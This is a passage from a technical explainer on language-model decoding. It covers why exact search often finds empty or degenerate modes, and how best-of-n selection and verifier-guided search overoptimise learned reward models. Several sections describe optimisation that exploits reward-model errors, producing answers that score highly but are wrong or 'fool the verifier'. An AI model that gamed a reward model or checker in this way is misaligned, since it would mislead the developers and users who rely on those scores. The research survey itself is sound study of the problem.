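Setting a minimum length to prevent empty translations mostly produced other very short ones instead. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source.

Length normalisation is a gentler remedy. It divides the log-probability by a power of the text's length:

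$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches this formula, with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the score is the average log-probability per token. In the rough calculation above, the 20-token translation would then score −0.5 and the empty text, whose one token is the end marker, would score −9.2, so the translation would rank far higher.

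Stahlberg and Byrne tested full normalisation ($\alpha = 1$) and also ran exact searches restricted to a single length. These searches take much longer. A highly probable empty text normally lets the program cut most branches early, and without it the bar is lower. The researchers therefore reported results for only 48.3% of the sentences:

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
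| Beam size 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Beam size 10, normalised | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, normalised | 36.4 | 1.03 |
| Exact, same length as the beam output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, same length as the reference | 37.9 | 1.01 |

Length normalisation raised the score of exact search by more than nine points but slightly lowered that of beam search. The best normalised result was still 0.6 points below plain beam search, and Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the method corrects the length without repairing the underlying model. Even so, normalisation removed nearly all the loss that exact search had caused on these sentences.

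Exact search matched beam search when its output was fixed to the length of the beam output, and beat it when fixed to the length of the reference translation, which a real system wouldn't have. Without normalisation, exact search scored 27.2 on these sentences but 2.1 on the full set, which was harder, so the remedies may work less well on long sentences.

### A flaw in the model or a flaw in seeking the mode

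Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model because, in their view, one that gives its highest probability to an empty text has not learned that a translation must convey the source's meaning. Earlier researchers had suggested several causes for the bias towards short outputs. One is that the model has to divide its probability between stopping and continuing before it has worked out the continuations, so it may reserve too little for all the longer translations. If this is the cause, better models should have better modes, and the lower rate in the larger model fits this.

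Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argued that even a perfect model can have a bad mode. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is the technical name for seeking the mode.) Suppose an input has $N$ good outputs, all equally likely. A small share $\epsilon$ of the training examples is noise, drawn evenly from $M$ bad outputs. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives each good output a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\epsilon/M$. A bad output becomes the mode when

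$$\epsilon > \frac{1}{1 + N/M}$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 possible bad outputs, a good translation remains the most probable output as long as the fraction of noise in the data is below 1/(1 + 20/10), or one third. For a scientific paper with $2^{100}$ possible good abstracts and the same 10 bad outputs, the limit falls to about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$.

No real dataset is that clean. If one training example in a trillion were noise, each bad output would have a probability of $10^{-13}$, while each good abstract would have about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The model's most probable output would therefore be a bad one, even though random sampling would produce a bad one only once in a trillion draws. Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and there are so few bad outputs that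 each is relatively probable.

Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar had already found evidence that it matters how many good outputs an input has. They trained the same kind of network to translate and to correct grammar. A sentence usually has many good translations but only a few sensible corrections. For grammar correction, larger beams did no harm, and beam search always found the mode, the most probable output, once the beam size exceeded 10. The mode held 40% of the probability on average. For translation, even a beam of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair they tested.

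This evidence fits both explanations. When most of the probability is spread over many good texts, a small amount misplaced on one bad text will make that text the most probable output, whether the cause is noisy data or a mistake by the model. The explanations can be separated by comparing how often bad outputs occur in the training data with how probable the model makes them. Either way, an empty mode counts as a model error in the sense that Germann and colleagues used. The explanations differ on whether better training would remove it.

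### Exact modes of language models

Yoshida and colleagues used Stahlberg and Byrne's search to find the most probable outputs of a Chinese-to-English translation model and four language models. Two of the language models, Alpaca and Guanaco, are versions of LLaMA-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, that their developers trained further to follow instructions or chat.

| Model | Inputs | Share with an empty mode |
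|---|---|---|
| MarianMT, Chinese to English | News sentences | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters), trained further on short stories | 1,571 stories without their last sentence | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | The same 1,000 | 16% |
| Guanaco | The same 1,000 | 7.7% |

An empty output can be a model's most probable output and still have a very low probability. The empty reply typically had a probability of about 1 in 9,000 under LLaMA-7B, 1 in 56,000 under Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 under Guanaco. Even so, it was Guanaco's most probable reply for 7.7% of the instructions.

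As Chinese source sentences grew longer, empty modes became more common even though the probability of an empty translation fell, because the probability of each individual good translation fell faster. LLaMA-7B tended to have empty modes for open-ended requests. The instructions for which its mode was not empty mostly asked for a fact with a single answer.

Some of the empty modes are probably due to model error. The story model gave the empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that this is an error, because the story data contained much less noise than that. They suspect that the further training had not fully overwritten what GPT-2 had learned about where texts end. The same may be true of Alpaca and Guanaco, whose further training data always contained full responses. The argument about noise shows that a model can have bad modes without being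 faulty, but the models in these tests were also faulty.

The larger models also had bad modes that weren't empty. Alpaca's mode for 46 of the 1,000 instructions was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA-7B's often repeated the prompt. Length normalisation can't reliably prevent these failures. When a translation model copies its input, the copy is about the right length. Even if the model copies with a probability of only one in a billion, the copy will be more probable than any good translation of a long enough sentence.

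### The best text of a given length

Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the most probable output of exactly a given length, up to 12 tokens. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's most probable output overall was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. Its most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a probability of about 1 in 15,000. Results for other sentences were similar. Outputs often broke off when the set length was too short for their content, but were otherwise nearly always fluent and relevant. All 30 randomly chosen fixed-length endings from the story model were grammatical and fitted the story.

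Fluent outputs were not always accurate. For a Chinese sentence that means "Leave your parents to me", the most probable 10-token translation was "Leave it to me to trust my parents".

These results suggest that the model's probabilities are a reasonable guide for comparing candidates of the same, suitable length. The probabilities fail for comparing a full answer with an empty one, because the probability of answering in full is split among many equally good answers. A more thorough search can therefore be safe if something else first rules out unsuitable candidates.

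Exact search was too slow to test this on translations of normal length, so Yoshida and colleagues used an approximate method, guiding the beam with a small classifier trained to predict how many tokens remained. When they fixed the target length at that of the reference translation and used a beam size of 5, the guided search found a more probable translation than ordinary beam search in 62.5% of cases and a less probable one in 26.4%. Its translations also scored higher on BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning (63.9 compared with 59.9), and almost the same on BLEU.

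For LLaMA-7B, they used a classifier that predicts whether a reply will be good, because length alone wouldn't exclude the model's repetitions. Three human raters preferred the classifier-guided replies 55.0% of the time and those from ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence about the model's own probabilities, because the classifier had learned from a reward model, which added outside information about quality.

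### Sampling instead of seeking the mode

Most systems that write open-ended text draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of searching for the most probable output. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, showed why this rarely produces an empty output. They drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from models for six language directions. On ordinary test sentences, between 2.8% and 33.3% of inputs, depending on the direction, had at least one empty translation, and those inputs typically had only one or two in the 1,000 draws. The samples also resembled human translations in length and word use, whereas beam search usually produced shorter texts.

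A mode can be unrepresentative even without any noise. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. Typical sequences contain about ten tails. Similarly, a text made up of the most predictable word at every step is unlike what people write and tends to be bland and repetitive.

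Eikema and Aziz went further and called the mode "essentially arbitrary" because it holds so little probability. In their English–German tests on news text, the distinct translations among 1,000 samples together held only 7% to 9% of the probability on average. This is a good reason not to rely on the mode, but it doesn't explain why the mode is so often empty, since an arbitrary pick from mostly reasonable translations would usually be reasonable. A better explanation is that many good translations split the probability between them, so a single bad output such as the empty one can be more probable than any of them.

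Sampling has the opposite weakness. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A perfect model's most probable story would have no mistakes, but its samples would contain ten on average. Only about one sample in 38,000 (0.9^100) would have none.

Real models have a similar problem with improbable tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together have 3% of the probability at each step. A text of 500 tokens would then almost certainly contain at least one, and the model would base everything that followed on it. Systems therefore sample from an edited distribution. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, usually 90% to 95%. According to Aboulalaâ, it is the default in deployed conversational systems. Lowering the temperature shifts more probability to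 the leading tokens. Both methods favour more probable tokens, but neither searches for the single most probable text.

For translation, a single random sample is usually a poor choice. Eikema and Aziz's English-to-German samples scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference, compared with 34.9 for beam search. They got better results with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples many translations and returns the one most similar on average to the rest. An empty text resembles none of the others, so this method doesn't choose it even if it is the most probable. With 30 samples, the method scored 31.5 on English to German, still below beam search. Across the directions with little training data, it averaged 26.0, compared with 24.3 for beam search. These comparisons may favor the method, because Eikema and Aziz used METEOR both to choose its translations and to grade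 them. Other systems rank their samples with a trained scorer, which can also give a bad translation the top score if there are enough samples.

### Beam search in 2026

Aboulalaâ writes that conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search. It remains suitable for translation, speech recognition and summarisation, where the input largely determines the output. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text generation methods, similarly distinguishes tasks whose output length is fairly predictable, such as translation, from open-ended ones such as dialogue.

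Translation researchers still use beam search, but with small beams. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) tested beam sizes of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and left out larger ones because earlier work had found them ineffective. Even within that range, the best size for the translation model NLLB-200 varied widely across 124 target languages.

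Beam search is also now used to measure how much training text a model has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses it to estimate the risk that a model will reproduce such text almost word for word. The researchers are looking for text that the model gives a high probability, so the score is much closer to the goal than it is in translation.

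Some systems now apply beam search to whole steps of reasoning rather than single tokens. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, scoring each model's reasoning steps by the probability it assigned to them. On 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic, widening the beam from 1 to 4 left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points. The results varied considerably between runs, and the larger drop is only about one and a half times its standard error. The evidence that wider search hurt is therefore weak, but there was no sign that it helped. The same search improved accuracy when a separately trained model scored the steps.

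Nobody appears to have published exact modes for language models newer or larger than the ones Yoshida and colleagues tested. They had to devise a new way to save memory to run exact search on even a 7-billion-parameter model, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls exhaustive search impractical for such models. It is therefore unknown how often a current chat model's most probable reply is empty. Alpaca and Guanaco had far fewer empty modes than LLaMA-7B, so training to answer questions may have made empty modes rarer. Ordinary use wouldn't reveal how common they are, because a model that samples its replies could have an empty mode for many prompts and almost never return an empty reply.

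## Choosing the best of many answers with a learned reward model

A language model that samples its replies at random will give answers of varying quality to the same question. Best-of-n samples several answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The choice now depends on the reward model rather than the language model's own probabilities, so an empty reply has no built-in advantage.

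Engineers usually train reward models on pairs of answers, labelled with which answer people preferred but not why. The network may learn to reward length or formatting instead of quality, and a search can then find answers that score well because of those features. The same selection method also works for partial solutions and robot plans, but this section covers whole answers.

### The arithmetic of selection

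Suppose an answer's true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is their sum. On average, half of the highest-scoring answer's score is quality and half is error.

Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 is an artefact that always gets the top score but has a true quality of −3. These numbers are invented for illustration:

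| Number of answers (n) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality of the winner, no artefacts | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Chance that an artefact is among the answers | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Expected quality of the winner, with artefacts | 1.05 | 1.3 | −1.05 | −3 |

Without artefacts, each tenfold increase in n brings a smaller gain in expected quality than the last. But the chance of drawing an artefact grows almost in proportion to n until it approaches certainty. With artefacts, expected quality therefore peaks at about 1.4 when n is around 60, then falls. An engineer who inspected 100 random answers would have a 90% chance of seeing no artefact, and a trial of best-of-10 would look like a clear success.

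The top row is a special case of a result that Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, prove for normally distributed quality and error. If $\sigma_G$ is the spread of true quality, $\sigma_E$ the spread of the error and $m_n$ the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers, the winner's expected quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_G\, m_n}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_E^2/\sigma_G^2}}$$

The numerator is what a perfect reward model would achieve, and $m_n$ grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. When the two spreads are equal, the learned reward model achieves 71% of the perfect model's result at every $n$. More searching still helps, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model.

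### Light and heavy tails

Noise can do more damage if its distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. A normal distribution has a light tail, so a value more than 5 standard deviations above the mean occurs only about three times in 10 million draws. An error that exceeds any number $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^3$ has a heavy tail, and it exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws on average.

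Suppose that quality is still normal, the error has this heavy tail, and an answer scores 10. The answer is far more likely to have ordinary quality and an error near 10 than a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because a quality of 5 is extremely rare. As n grows, the winning scores consist almost entirely of error, and the winner's expected quality falls back to that of a random answer. If the error were normal too, a high score would usually reflect both high quality and a large error.

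Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found the same divide when developers train a language model to raise its score while a penalty keeps it close to the original model. If the error in the score is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some trained models can reach arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the original. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for a lack of improvement, but the failure is serious if the training was supposed to make the model safe.

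The tail of the error distribution can matter more than a predictor's correlation with true quality, which is the usual measure of its accuracy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* estimates how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.99 and normal errors, its formula implies that the score remains a useful guide until selection narrows to roughly the top one in 50 billion. At the same correlation, with a common type of heavy-tailed error and a quality that has a fixed maximum, the recommended limit is the top 14%, or about the best of seven. Selecting the top 1% safely in that case would require a correlation of 0.99995.

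The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 continuations from each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores had an irregular shape, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. They use this pattern to predict the highest score from a small sample, then devote the remaining budget to the most promising partial answer. Their method seeks a high score, so if the reward model is already being overoptimised, the method will make the chosen answers worse sooner.

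### Errors that depend on the answer

The reassuring result about light tails assumes error is independent of quality. Critics find this implausible because it rules out extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may score ordinary answers accurately but overrate long, confident answers that contain a mistake. The artefacts in the table also violate the assumption, since their huge errors always come with low quality.

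If errors aren't independent of quality, they can spoil selection even when they are unbiased and light-tailed. Improving a predictor only on the best candidates can even make selection worse. Suppose that quality is standard normal and that the error has a standard deviation of 2 for every answer. The winner's expected quality then grows without limit as n increases. If the reward model becomes perfect for answers with a quality below −1 or above 1, the winner's expected quality approaches only 1, because excellent answers no longer receive large positive errors and lose to mediocre answers that do.

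If a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality, even extreme selection does no worse on average than picking an answer at random. This guarantee no longer holds if the errors depend on quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* describes errors that have the same mean and variance at every level of quality but heavier tails where quality is lower. With such errors, expected quality falls without limit as selection tightens.

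### How far best-of-n can move the output

Best-of-n has a safeguard that exact search lacks. It can only return an answer that is among the n draws. If the language model writes answer $y$ with probability $P(y)$, the chance that it appears at least once in n draws is at most $nP(y)$, so

$$P_{\text{best-of-}n}(y) \le n\,P(y)$$

However bad the reward model, best-of-n sampling can make any answer, or any class of answers, at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. If one answer in a million is an artefact, best-of-100 returns an artefact at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. An exact search for the highest score would return one every time if an artefact scored highest. Best-of-100 also can't make a rare brilliant answer more than 100 times as common. Quantilisation, a proposal for limiting how hard an AI system optimises, relies on a similar bound.

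The safeguard weakens as n grows, even if the reward model's average error is low. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the model's mean squared error on ordinary answers. If all the error falls on one answer in n, that answer's score can be wrong by $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, because $\frac{1}{n}(\varepsilon\sqrt{n})^2 = \varepsilon^2$. A set of n draws will often contain such an answer.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this idea into a proof. In their construction, the language model writes the misleading answer with a probability of at least $3/n$, so it appears in more than 95% of sets. The loss compared with the best policy is then at least

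$$(1-e^{-3})\sqrt{\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{32}}$$

Quadrupling n doubles this minimum loss. The construction is a worst case, and a real reward model with the same average error may do much better. But an engineer can't tell from the average error alone which kind of reward model they have.

Comparing best-of-n with training requires a measure of how far each method moves a model's output. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution $Q$ and an original distribution $P$, it is the average of $\ln\big(Q(y)/P(y)\big)$ over answers drawn from $Q$. It is zero when the two are identical. For best-of-n, if no two answers tie, it equals

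$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3, so moving best-of-n further from the original model takes a rapidly growing number of answers.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require people to judge huge numbers of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on preference labels from the gold model. The gold model in this set-up is generally much larger than the proxies, because human preferences are too complex for a limited network to capture fully (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*).

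Gao and colleagues then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They used best-of-n and also reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score with two curves:

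$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Each method has its own values of the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that gain.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If gold quality peaked at n = 150, the curve would return to zero at an n of around 25 million. Nobody would draw that many answers, so in practice best-of-n is more likely to lose part of its gain than all of it. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance. Training isn't subject to the n-fold bound, so it can cover that distance without drawing millions of answers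 to each question.

Reinforcement learning took more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise, but the relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods. The same KL divergence therefore corresponds to different degrees of optimisation, which makes it a poor unit for comparing search budgets across methods.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimisation, as one would expect if overoptimisation comes from gaps in what the proxy has learned. With the reward model held fixed, larger language models wrote better answers and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, and the gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence.

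Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, the usual way to stop reinforcement learning from drifting too far. It raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. This suggests that developers could get the same quality by stopping the training earlier.

These curves describe how one network's scores diverge from another's. A gold model also has flaws, and people might reject some answers that both networks score highly. Even if human ratings also rise and then fall, their peaks and coefficients may be different.

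### Predicting a reversal on questions with a right answer

Researchers can also measure true quality on mathematics and programming problems, where they can check the answers while a reward model chooses among them. Best-of-n succeeds on such a problem only if the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used this condition in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* to work out when accuracy should rise as n grows and when it should start to fall.

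Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect answers are normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of n scores from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The means matter most when n is small, but as n grows, the group with the larger spread wins. That allows four patterns:

| | Correct scores have the larger spread | Incorrect scores have the larger spread |
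|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers score higher on average** | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| **Incorrect answers score higher on average** | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy keeps falling |

A reward model can rank a random correct answer above a random incorrect one most of the time and still fail when it is used to pick the best of many answers. Tests that compare pairs of answers measure the property that matters when the number of sampled answers goes from one to two.

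For the pattern that rises and then falls, the top incorrect score catches up with the top correct score at about

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

This is an estimate of where the two maxima cross, and the best n may differ somewhat. In simulations with normal scores, it matched the observed peak well.

Because of the exponential, small differences between reward models lead to very different budgets. Yano and colleagues report average means and variances for several reward models. These averages give an $n^*$ of about 20 for RAMO, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, on the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark, and about 25,000 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on the harder MATH benchmark. Both figures are rough, since the averages cover many problems and a slight change in either spread would shift $n^*$ a great deal.

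Real scores are also only approximately normal. For one reward model's scores on MATH answers, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test in 40% of cases for correct answers and 45% for incorrect ones. The formula for $n^*$ assumes normal scores, but the broader theory depends only on which group has the stronger upper tail.

The theory also shows how much weaker a reward model is than an exact checker. If each draw is correct with probability $p$, an exact checker fails only when all $n$ draws are wrong, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially, roughly as $e^{-np}$. With normally distributed scores, the failure rate of even a reward model that keeps improving falls only roughly as a power of $n$.

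### How often accuracy reverses

To test these predictions, Yano and colleagues used a collection of 10,000 answers to each problem, covering 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. They scored the answers with six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score but incorrect answers had a larger spread of scores, which are the conditions for an eventual reversal.

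This doesn't mean that accuracy actually fell in 71% of cases. The crossing point may lie far beyond any budget that a developer would use, and the condition is exact only for normal scores. For the four reward models with tabulated results, accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising at n = 8,192. On the problems where the researchers had observed a reversal, it fell sharply:

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Reversing problems, n = 32 | Reversing problems, n = 8,192 |
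|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The researchers picked out the reversing problems because accuracy fell on them, so the n at which it began to fall is more informative than the fall itself. For the three Skywork models, accuracy on these problems peaked at an n of 256 or 512, well above what many applications would use. For the Allen Institute model, it was already falling at 64.

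The rising average hides these losses because more draws help on other problems, especially hard ones where a small sample may contain no correct answer. A developer who looks only at the average would keep increasing n and make some answers reliably wrong. Going from 32 to 8,192 answers took 256 times as much sampling and raised the average by only about 3 to 6 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues did see average accuracy eventually fall with all three small reward models they tested on GSM8K, using answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Two were Skywork models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. The third, released in 2023 by the OpenAssistant project, performed better than either, but its accuracy still fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512.

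The size of the reward models probably explains part of the difference, as Gao and colleagues' results suggest. The difficulty of the problems may matter too. The Llama model already solves most GSM8K problems, so drawing more answers does little to uncover correct ones and mainly gives the reward model more chances to pick a wrong one.

These experiments suggest that reversal is common on individual problems and with small reward models, but does not always show up in the average. They cover mathematics, formal proofs, code and logic puzzles. Much less is known about open-ended writing and advice, which people often use reward models to judge.

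### Stopping early

One remedy is to stop drawing answers before additional ones do harm. A system in use can't calculate $n^*$ directly, because its answers aren't labelled as correct or incorrect. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores drawn so far and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other curve is wider and the number of answers drawn has passed the estimated $n^*$, the system stops. It always draws at least 32 answers, because the approximation is unreliable with fewer.

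With a maximum of 8,192 answers, this rule saved 21% to 32% of the draws for the four reward models in the table. Accuracy over all problems hardly changed for the three Skywork models and rose from 34.3% to 35.0% for the Allen Institute model. On the reversing problems, the rule recovered only part of the loss. Accuracy with the smallest Skywork model rose from 3.7% to 7.9%, which is still only half its accuracy at n = 32.

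The rule can also confuse correct answers with incorrect ones, as it would in the 11% of cases where incorrect answers had the higher average score. This does harm mainly when correct answers also have the larger spread, because the system then stops before accuracy recovers. Both conditions held in 1.4% of cases.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues keep the full sampling budget but change how they score answers. They assume that a reward model is reliable only on typical answers, so they subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this approach pessimism because it replaces an uncertain estimate with a deliberately low one.

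To measure unfamiliarity, they train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features, the numbers that it computes partway through processing an answer. The training set contains up to 5,000 ordinary answers from the language model and needs no human labels. On similar answers the second network's predictions are accurate, while on unusual ones its error tends to be larger. The adjusted score is

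$$\hat{r}_{\text{pess}}(y) = \hat{r}(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{r}(y)$ is the original score, $T(y)$ the reward model's features, $P(y)$ the second network's prediction of them and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty.

They trained the second network on answers to GSM8K questions and then also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The reward model was the one from OpenAssistant:

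| Benchmark | Selection by | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

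On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points and removed most of the decline. The paper highlights a relative gain of 15.5%, which compares peak accuracy with the penalty to the accuracy of the reward model alone at n = 512. The gain over the reward model's peak was 3.3 points. A developer who knew the best n would therefore benefit much less than one who had set it too high.

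On the two other benchmarks, using the penalty alone to choose the most familiar answer worked better than combining it with the reward model. This reward model evidently made the selection worse there, so these results are weak evidence of how the penalty would work with a good one.

Part of the benefit may come from formatting. The instructions asked for the final number in a particular form, and typical answers usually used it. In one example, the reward model ranked a long answer with an arithmetic mistake and the wrong format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems many answers contain the right number but don't follow the format, and that the penalty filters these out. A simple format check might have given some of the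 same improvement.

The design of the second network matters more than how accurately it predicts the reward model's features. More accurate versions selected slightly worse answers, because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well and so failed to flag them. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network also weakened the method, and accuracy at n = 512 reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting in the same test.

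Scoring each answer takes two extra network passes, which can run in parallel and use about as much compute as the original scoring. Developers also have to train the second network and choose $\lambda$. More fundamentally, the method would penalise an original and correct answer for being unusual, and it would not protect against a mistake that the language model makes very often.

### Other ways to restrain the choice

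The method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* limits how far the whole distribution of chosen answers can move from the language model's own distribution. Huang and colleagues proved that the method makes the best possible use of a reward model with a given average error, and that its performance doesn't decline as n grows. According to Yu and colleagues, it is too cautious in practice and seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. It restrains all unusual answers equally, even those that the reward model scores correctly.

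The optimal method also depends on how success is defined. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure how often the chosen answer would win a direct comparison, instead of its average true reward. This is closer to how developers train and test reward models. By that measure, earlier alternatives to best-of-n are provably suboptimal. Plain best-of-n can still overoptimise, so they propose a variant that remains statistically optimal and provably doesn't overoptimise.

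Other researchers use data to set the degree of caution. HedgeTune uses validation examples whose true quality is known. Best-of-Tails, described in *Whether or Where?* (2026), estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and selects more cautiously when it is heavier. Developers can also combine the scores of several reward models, on the theory that an artefact is less likely to inflate the scores from all of them. Such ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it, and they can't correct a mistake that all the models learned from the same data. Training several large reward models is also expensive.

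## Step-by-step search guided by a learned verifier

Best-of-n scores only finished answers, so it uses as much compute on a solution that goes wrong in its second line as on a correct one. A verifier that can score unfinished solutions lets a system drop bad attempts early and use the saved compute on the others. Dalal and colleagues point out that best-of-n is the special case of this search with only one step.

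### From ranking answers to scoring steps

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a verifier to predict that label. When the verifier chose among 100 new solutions, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

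Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, which the researchers attributed to solutions that "fool the verifier". Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer improved accuracy further. With 100 solutions, letting the top three to five vote worked best, and with 3,200, letting about the top 30 vote did.

Researchers have since used two kinds of verifier to score partial solutions. An outcome verifier estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. A step verifier predicts whether the steps so far are correct. A correct but useless step should get a high score from a step verifier and a lower one from an outcome verifier.

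A step verifier may also fail on solutions from a different language model than the one that wrote its training solutions. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, trained a verifier on a public set of human step labels and found that even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspected the cause was that GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions, while their own came from PaLM 2. They then generated new labels automatically, by completing each partial solution many times and checking the answers.

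### Why discarding early is risky

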